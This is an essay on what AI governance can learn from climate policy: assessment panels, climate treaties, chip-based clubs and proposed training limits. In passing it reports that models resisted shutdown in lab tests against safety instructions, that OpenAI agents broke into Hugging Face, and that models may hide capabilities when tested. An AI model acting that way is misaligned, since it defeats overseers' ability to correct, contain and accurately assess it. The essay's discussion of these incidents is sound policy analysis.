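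AI could affect many more people, in places and at times that nobody can predict. Resources argues that tens of millions of American workers could lose their jobs if governments don't plan, though it notes that the extent of the losses is debated. It suggests retraining, wider public health coverage, wage insurance and perhaps a basic income. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job, so it doesn't help people who can't find another job. If a clerk who earned $50,000 finds work at $36,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $7,000 a year.

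Early evidence suggests a different gap in these plans. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the job market as a whole that year. The findings can both be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, wage insurance and redundancy pay will miss many of the people it harms, because they will have had no job to lose.

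### Do AI companies behave like oil companies?

Many fossil-fuel companies fought climate policy because they had a great deal to lose from it. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped found the Global Climate Coalition, which campaigned against binding limits on emissions and emphasised doubts about the science. A plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The campaigners only had to create doubt, because an unsure public was unlikely to demand expensive policies. Yet in 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that most of the warming projections made by Exxon's own scientists between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate.

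AI companies have been far more open about the danger of their products than fossil fuel companies were. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* counts this as an advantage over climate politics, and Resources says the companies have pushed for federal action for years. But some have also lobbied against stricter rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the most powerful models should need a licence. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models from automatically counting as high-risk under the AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, which the governor vetoed.

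The AI industry is also divided. Anthropic said the amended California bill would probably do more good than harm. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in 2026. A company can call for regulation in general without accepting any specific rule, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

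Opponents of AI rules also have less need to manufacture doubt, because experts disagree about the risks. This makes it hard to tell honest sceptics from those with a commercial interest. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people played down the incident as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off. That was relevant, but it also made the break-in easier to dismiss. The essay suggests that American companies may find talk of a race with China similarly convenient.

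### Advice from climate campaigners

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* urges the AI safety movement to be patient. Many of the details of the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest US climate law when it passed in 2022, came from organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. The essay recommends building similar organisations for AI before anyone agrees on a full programme, and winning small victories along the way. It also calls for people who worry about spam, jobs and extinction to campaign together, as people who worry about heatwaves and rising seas do.

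*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners relied too much on facts and fear, which left many people feeling helpless. It advises talking about everyday concerns. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of respondents were worried about job losses and 27% about AI that escapes human control. The essay also warns against treating adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. He later changed his mind, but flood defences and similar measures are still underfunded. For AI, adaptation could mean preparing hospitals and banks for attacks that nobody manages to prevent.

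A broad coalition is harder to keep together for AI than for the climate. Heatwaves and rising seas have the same cause, so people who fear either have reason to want lower emissions. But a voter who fears unemployment from AI might be content with a generous fund and retraining, which would leave the models just as dangerous. Slower development could help with both unemployment and dangerous models, but so far it is a less popular demand than jobs or child safety.

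Visible campaigning helped climate policy more than one reader of the 2023 essay allowed. The German solar law came from a coalition government that included the Green Party, which had grown out of protest movements. The reader had objected that such campaigning mostly harmed climate policy, and credited the progress to quiet subsidies and the market.

Time is a bigger problem, since the Inflation Reduction Act came 34 years after the IPCC was founded. The 2023 essay assumed that the really serious risks from AI were still some way off, but accepted that either safety work would have to move faster than climate policy had or governments would have to slow AI down. *Notes from the other existential risk* also concedes that AI campaigners may have less time, and gives this as a reason to learn from other people's mistakes.

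Changing public opinion over decades may not be an option, but laws can still be drafted before a crisis. The essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. The electricity industry's draft law on grid reliability was one such idea, ready for Congress to pass after the 2003 blackout.

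## Has scientific assessment moved governments to act?

A draft law is only useful in a crisis if governments already accept the problem is real. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, is the main body that has tried to persuade them about climate change, and it published its first report in 1990. Two newer bodies now do similar work for AI.

### How governments and scientists write an IPCC report

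The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, and volunteer scientists write its reports in roughly these steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline, which determines the questions the report will cover.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses the authors.
3. The authors assess published research and state how confident they are in their main findings.
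4. Reviewers comment in three rounds. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, experts go first, then experts and governments together, and finally governments comment on the summary for policymakers.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They also accept the full report, which under the IPCC's rules means agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating every line.

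Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and more than 600 contributing authors for just one volume of the climate assessment that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began publishing in 2013. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Approval makes the findings hard for governments to disown. As *The Politics of Approval* explains, ministers, journalists and negotiators reuse the summary's sentences, and a country that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it false later. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit approval with winning political support from all 195 member governments, and describe the assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement.

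A government can approve a scientific summary and still refuse to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the annual UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

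Approval also makes the summary more cautious, because delegates can remove true statements even though the authors can block false ones. After the 2014 session, the economist Robert Stavins, who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut most of his part of the summary, sometimes over objections from only one or two countries. The material stayed in the chapter, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

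The other drawback is delay. By April 2026 governments had failed at five sessions in a row to agree on when the next IPCC reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute. Some want them in 2028, in time for a review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want a later date and argue that developing countries need more time to study the drafts, which is a real difficulty for a small ministry. But Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that most countries, including the least developed ones and small island states, support the earlier date. Climate Analytics (2025) had warned that late reports would lose their formal place in the review, and that this would be a victory for fossil-fuel interests. A government that dislikes the IPCC's findings can therefore argue for a later publication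 date instead of disputing them.

### Two assessments of AI

The first AI body grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 100 experts contribute, and the secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report covers only general-purpose AI and focuses on its capabilities, its risks and how well the known safeguards work.

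The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution passed without a vote, sets the Panel's rules. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without recommending policies. The resolution excludes military AI, so the Panel can't assess military uses, which are one of the main reasons governments are racing each other to develop AI.

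| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Governments (195 in 2025), with hundreds of volunteer authors | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts |
| Role of governments | Set the outline, nominate authors, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and discuss the findings |
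| Frequency | A full assessment every six to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on single topics |
| Scope | Climate science, effects and responses | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

The agreement of 2025 lasted only until February 2026, when the United States asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue (a yearly meeting set up by the same resolution) a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, rejected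 the Panel before it had published anything.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It also reports that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

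The Panel contrasts job losses among young Americans, like those described earlier, with Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes this as evidence that a country's institutions change how AI affects its workers. That may be right, but the American figure covers only people aged 22 to 25, so part of the difference could come from studying different groups of workers.

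Five days after the report came out, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups, such as companies and charities, put safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first.

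A shared report doesn't change that order of priorities, which is rational. A government with no frontier developer in its country can do little about how companies train models, but it can ask for chips and teachers.

The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs but no commitments. It will meet again in New York in May 2027 and so far has no mandate to meet after that. The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

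Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which participants saw the UN report and the International AI Safety Report as converging on the same risks. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be, because Bengio leads one report and co-leads the other, and both draw on much the same research.

### How much say should governments have?

The UN Panel's design was a compromise that left several people unhappy. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says those countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the Panel's 40 members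 work mainly for large American ones.

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadrien Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the scientific assessment of AI between a UN process that deeply involved governments and a separate report by independent experts. There are now two reports, but governments have less say over the UN one than the paper proposed.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, describe how governments could be more deeply involved. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the yearly report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, by contrast, one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for days. Morse and colleagues expect countries to publicise and use a report they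 have approved.

Others think the Panel isn't independent enough as it is. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that this isn't evidence of undue influence. They also complain that the report presents a broad consensus and hides who disagreed about what, even though documenting disagreement is part of the Panel's job. Dignum supports the idea of the Panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

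Morse and colleagues want the experts to include every credible position, and Tucker and colleagues want competing views set out with the evidence for each, so the two camps disagree less than they appear to. The Panel could do both without giving governments any control over the text. Governments could publish their own dissents alongside the report, which would show where they stand without delaying it.

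If governments had approved the Panel's report, the US administration might have found it harder to dismiss. But because the administration regards the Panel itself as an overreach, it would probably have used an approval session to weaken the report, or stayed away. A long negotiation would also harm the Panel more than the IPCC, because the Panel must report every year.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* entirely rejects the IPCC as a model for AI. The institute, a free-market think tank that has long opposed climate regulation, published the article soon after the Bletchley summit. The article repeats three complaints about the IPCC: its reports are too pessimistic, scientists feel pressure to conform, and governments fill the author teams with people who share their views.

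The temperature record doesn't support the charge of pessimism. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 climate model projections made between 1970 and 2007, including those in early IPCC reports. Once they allowed for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 matched the warming that followed. The worry about conformity is more serious for AI, because experts disagree more and nobody can yet check most of their predictions. A single agreed text could make a guess look like a finding. The institute also feared that an AI panel might end up approving models before release, but the UN Panel has no such power and, according to UN News, won't set rules or enforce standards.

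### Did the IPCC's reports reduce emissions?

Critics of the IPCC point out that emissions have risen by more than half since its first report. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024.

Some agreements and laws, however, do cite the reports. Countries adopted the first climate convention two years after the first assessment. The clearest case is a British law. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country's target of an 80% cut by 2050 was still adequate. The advisers relied heavily on the IPCC's findings and recommended net zero, meaning the country would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. Parliament made this target law in June 2019. The assessment therefore helped change the law, though the law sets a target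 and does not by itself cut emissions.

Neither side can say what would have happened without the IPCC. Emissions might have risen further. Their growth slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to less than 1% a year in the past decade, but cheap solar power and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry would explain much of that slowdown even if the IPCC's reports had no influence.

Every government received the same assessments, yet Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 while China's carbon dioxide emissions have more than quadrupled. Other factors must account for the difference, such as how rich each country already was and what its industries made. So assessment isn't enough to produce action, but it may still be necessary, since it is hard to imagine a government adopting net zero without some authority to say how far emissions had to fall.

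The earlier example of 100 countries suggests why good information has achieved so little by itself. Each country counted only $1 of the $100 of harm from each tonne, so it cut 1 million tonnes instead of 100 million. If a new report convinced everyone that the harm was really $200, each country would count $2 and cut 2 million tonnes, but the best cut would rise to 200 million. The gap between what countries do and what they should do would double.

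Information could matter more in a race between two AI developers. In the earlier example, a credible assessment could persuade both that the accident risk from each developer that rushes lowers each developer's payoff by 40 instead of 15.

| | The rival is cautious | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer is cautious | 50 | −30 |
| This developer rushes | 20 | −40 |

Each developer is now better off being cautious whatever its rival does, so they need neither a treaty nor an inspector. In this example, the change comes once the figure passes 30. Unlike with climate change, a developer bears a large part of the damage itself. This wouldn't work for harms that fall mostly on outsiders, such as lost jobs. Both sides would also have to believe an estimate of the danger, and neither AI report contains one that precise.

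### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

AI companies own much of the evidence about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that private firms produced 91% of notable new models in 2025, and that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. University scientists could reach the same conclusions about warming as Exxon's scientists because they could study the atmosphere themselves, but researchers outside a frontier AI developer can't run experiments on a model it hasn't released.

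The UN Panel is in a weak position to change this because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and it has no power to demand data. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The Panel could at least say, for each important claim, who ran the test and whether anyone independent has repeated it.

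AI also changes between reports, whereas carbon dioxide behaves as it did in 1990, so the IPCC has been able to spend decades improving the same estimates. Its first report put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and by 2021 it had narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. AI's best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN Panel. An assessment begun in January 2025 on the IPCC's schedule would come out in 2031 or 2032.

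Yearly reports reduce this problem but don't remove it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within weeks of the preliminary report, and the next annual report isn't due until May 2027. The Panel can publish briefs in between, though Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny. Some models can also now tell when someone is testing them and might hide what they can do, which faster reporting can't fix. The Panel treats this as a reason to study models' internal workings and to track how they behave after release.

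Both of those need access that only companies can give or governments can require. Some of the laws described earlier could help. From 2027, for example, California must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the serious safety incidents that developers report to it. That would give the Panel a source that developers haven't selected, although developers would still be the first to decide what counted as an incident.

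## Which climate agreements could work for AI?

A government that makes its AI companies share evidence or slow down may simply give an advantage to a rival government that doesn't. Climate negotiators have faced the same problem since the 1990s. Three of their agreements, and a fourth that exists mainly in economic models, suggest different ways to address it.

### Kyoto and the missing country

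The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrialised countries binding limits on emissions for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5% below the 1990 level. A country could cut emissions at home or buy credits from elsewhere. If it still exceeded its limit, it had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%.

Developing countries, including China, had no limits, because they were poorer and had caused much less of the warming. As Perlo explains, American politicians thought a cap would handicap their economy if China could keep burning coal freely. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

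In 2016 Igor Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that stayed to the end had complied, although nine had to use credits. Perlo's criticism that many participating countries fell short of their targets is therefore too harsh. Some targets were easy, because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before countries negotiated them. Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew in 2011 and paid nothing. A country could also escape the 30% penalty by refusing a limit for the next period.

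Kyoto's main weakness was participation. An AI treaty would need fewer members, since the United States and China have most of the computing power, and China is too close to the frontier for anyone to offer it an exemption, as Kyoto did. But the United States would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. In 1997, senators worried about losing factories to China. Senators voting on an AI treaty would also worry about losing a military advantage.

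### Paris and the pledges that don't add up

Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and makes a new pledge every five years. A collective review, the global stocktake, compares countries' combined efforts with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. A country faces no penalty for a weak or broken pledge, so the agreement relies on embarrassment and pressure from voters.

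In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The pledges would reduce emissions in 2035 by about 15% from their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C would require a cut of about 35%, and limiting it to 1.5°C would require 55%. Ten years earlier the projections were 3 to 3.5°C, so the outlook has improved, though some of the improvement is due to cheap solar power.

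The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also announced that the country would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the agreement was made.

*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from the opinion newsletter Dossier, treats the Paris Agreement as a warning against slowing AI. It says the United States bound itself to drastic emissions cuts, while China promised only to stop increasing its emissions by about 2030 and then did nothing. The newsletter is right that the two pledges were very unequal, as happens when countries write their own. But the American target wasn't legally binding, and the United States missed it. China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity six years early.

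At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Each company wrote its own framework, as each country writes its own climate target.

AI governance has no counterpart to the global stocktake, though, and creating one would be hard. Reviewers can add up climate pledges because they are all measured in tonnes of emissions, and then compare the total with what a temperature goal allows. They could not add one AI company's promise to hire an auditor to another's promise to protect its model weights. Partial success also helps less in AI, because one careless developer can cause a catastrophe even if the others keep their promises.

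### What made the Montreal Protocol work

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans, were destroying it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended almost all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

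Four parts of the agreement supported one another.

| Part | In the ozone agreement | Nearest thing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out | Dates for ending production of listed chemicals | Proposed limits on training, with none in force |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals that did the same jobs | Specialised systems for some tasks, but nothing that replaces a general-purpose model |
| Fund | Rich countries paid the extra costs of poorer ones | Requests from poorer countries for chips and training, with no safety conditions attached |
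| Trade limits | Members couldn't trade the chemicals with outsiders | Export controls on chips, which don't depend on the buyer's safety rules |

The most important difference between CFCs and frontier AI is that frontier AI has no substitute. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell the chemicals that replaced them. A frontier developer that had to abandon its next model could only keep selling its current ones, while still paying for data centres it built for larger models.

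Apart from its terms, the agreement had the advantage that the United States stood to gain from complying whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted. The United States therefore had no reason to free ride, and the trade limits only had to persuade countries with less at stake. An AI agreement could start from the same position if the governments of the leading countries believed that an accident would hurt them badly enough. But nobody can estimate the harm from a new AI model the way the agency estimated the cancers that a thinner ozone layer would cause.

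### How a climate club works

For carbon, where each country does gain by free riding, the American economist William Nordhaus proposed a different solution in 2015. In his climate club, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries that don't. A country joins if

C − b < P

Here C is the country's cost of meeting the club's carbon price, b is its own benefit from its extra emissions cuts, and P is what it would lose to the tariff by staying out.

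Suppose joining would cost a country $10 billion a year more than it would gain, and the country exports $300 billion of goods a year to the club. If its exporters have to absorb the tariff, a 3% rate would cost the country $9 billion, so it would stay out. A 4% rate would cost it $12 billion, so it would join. But the tariff puts less pressure on countries to belong as the club shrinks. If members that buy half of those exports left, the same 4% tariff would cost only $6 billion, and this country would leave too.

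In Nordhaus's model of 15 world regions, no club that cut emissions much survived without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of only 2 or 3% was enough to keep nearly every region in. At $50 it took about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff couldn't hold a large coalition together. The tariff has to rise this quickly because the cost of cutting emissions grows faster than the carbon price. If the cost rises with the square of the cut, doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost, while doubling the tariff only about doubles the penalty for staying out.

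No government has started a club of this kind. The Climate Club that the G7 countries founded in 2022 has no tariffs. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods. The charge protects European factories from cheaper, dirtier competitors, but it puts much less pressure on other governments than a tariff on everything they export would.

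A small climate club has little leverage over outsiders, and its members have to make expensive emissions cuts at home while cheaper cuts abroad aren't made. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes asking less of outsiders. Countries in the first tier choose their own carbon price. The rest have to charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs, and the first tier sets the fraction just low enough to avoid a trade war. This gives the first tier a reason to raise its own price, because each increase also raises everyone else's.

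In Iverson's model, the United States and the European Union would form the first tier and set their carbon price at 60% of the global harm from a tonne of emissions. Everyone else would charge 43% of that price.

| Arrangement | Cut in global emissions, as a share of the best cut |
|---|---|
| Every country acts alone | 7% |
| Ordinary club of the US and EU | 9% |
| Tiered club in which the US and EU cooperate | 32% |
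| Tiered club in which they don't | 16% |

Iverson also cites a model by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour in which a club built around the United States, the EU and China achieves 68% of the optimal cut in emissions. China's membership would therefore be very valuable, but Iverson finds that China would not gain from helping to lead a tiered club. The estimates all assume that governments weigh costs and benefits rationally and carry out their threats. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, so it would be hard to rely on it to enforce a carbon price.

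### What could an AI club withhold?

A club for AI safety could exclude outsiders from something more valuable than a low tariff. Its members could refuse to sell them advanced chips, or to let them rent chips in the cloud. The condition for joining becomes

C − b < V(1 − s)

C is now the cost of the club's safety rules, and b is the country's own benefit from following them. V is the value of access to the club's chips and cloud services, and s is the share of that value the country could replace by itself.

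Suppose access is worth $100 billion a year to a country and the rules have a net cost of $30 billion. A country with no chip industry would lose the full $100 billion by staying out, so it joins. A country that can replace half the value would lose $50 billion, so it also joins. One that can replace 80% would lose only $20 billion, so it stays out. The threat of losing access is strongest against countries that couldn't build a frontier model anyway. Their membership still helps somewhat because it stops developers from moving there to escape the rules.

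The most important potential outsider is China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China may buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence but has ordered few of them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks this is because China is building its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. If he is right about the delay, a threat to withhold the best chips would be powerful for some time. But each year of restrictions also gives Chinese companies a guaranteed market for home-made chips. Trump made the same point in November 2026, when he said he would accept selling China no chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying, "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

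Current US restrictions on chip sales to China have a more basic flaw as a penalty for staying outside a club. A penalty changes a country's behaviour only if the country can avoid it by complying. The United States restricts sales to stay ahead, and China can't get the restrictions lifted by adopting safety rules. In November the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. To give China a reason to join, the United States would have to offer it better chips if it complied, which would give up part of the lead the restrictions protect.

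China can also retaliate. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Chipmakers need some of these minerals.

Two rival groups of countries have already formed. Pax Silica, led by the United States, has grown to 26 signatories since December 2025 and aims to secure the supply chains for AI. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and it now has 37 members. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Neither group makes access to technology depend on safety. If one did, a country that disliked the conditions could turn to the other, which would weaken the threat of losing access.

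Withholding the models themselves is possible but clumsy. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

Countries without frontier developers could use their customers as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. This comes closer to Nordhaus's club, because a developer can't produce a substitute for foreign customers, whereas China can make its own chips.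 However, the United States might retaliate with tariffs, and market access gives these countries no direct leverage over a model that a company uses only internally.

### Treaties that would stop large training runs

Some researchers want limits on training itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for that purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The main rules are as follows:

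1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
2. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
3. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
4. Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.
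5. Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They can also impose sanctions or, if those fail, take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The restrictions would last until certain conditions were met, including that researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years.

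The limits are strict. The upper one, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could hardly exceed the upper limit. The same cluster could reach 10²² operations, the level below which nobody needs approval, in about 18 days.

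The draft bans research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its limits, as they weaken any fixed limit on compute. The ban is also the hardest part of the draft to accept. Climate treaties can restrict what people burn without banning research on combustion. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But weapons researchers mostly work for governments, while AI researchers work for private companies and often publish what they find.

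Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years. They think the two countries could bring in or restrain the rest, which is plausible, since almost everyone else depends on one or both of them for chips. They admit that governments don't yet want such a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a related plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

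A conditional treaty would require less at the start. In a version that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, auditors would examine each model trained above a compute threshold, its security and its developer's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

This design handles disagreement about the danger better than an immediate ban does. A government that puts the chance of a pause at 10% will give the losses from one only a tenth of their full weight when deciding whether to sign, while a more worried government gets the assurance it wants. The difficulty comes later, when the institutes would have to agree that a model had crossed the line. Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that the tests might be inconclusive. The institutes would also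 have to announce their finding when the model was at its most valuable, and a government that wanted the model could still leave the treaty.

### A blacklist instead of a treaty

Robert Trager, who helps run an AI governance institute at Oxford, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI isn't achievable for now. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body, based mainly on a model from banking, that governments could set up within months.

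The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks that mishandle risky customers can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners they need to make dollar payments, so many stop doing business with blacklisted countries. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards.

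Trager's AI body would work in much the same way:

1. Members agree on standards. These could forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under close supervision.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law.
3. The body certifies governments that meet the standards and names those that don't.
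4. Members can refuse to buy AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud services or the most capable models.

This is a climate club with safety standards in place of a carbon price, and it doesn't need a Senate vote, which Kyoto would probably have lost. It also fixes the flaw in current chip controls, because a country could regain access by changing its laws. Trager expects Beijing and Washington to join, especially if their trading partners do. Those partners have leverage because the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Germany supplies optical equipment, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply essential materials. American companies need these suppliers too, so s is low even for the United States. However, several suppliers rely on American troops or weapons for their defence,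 and it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off Nvidia over a weak American safety law.

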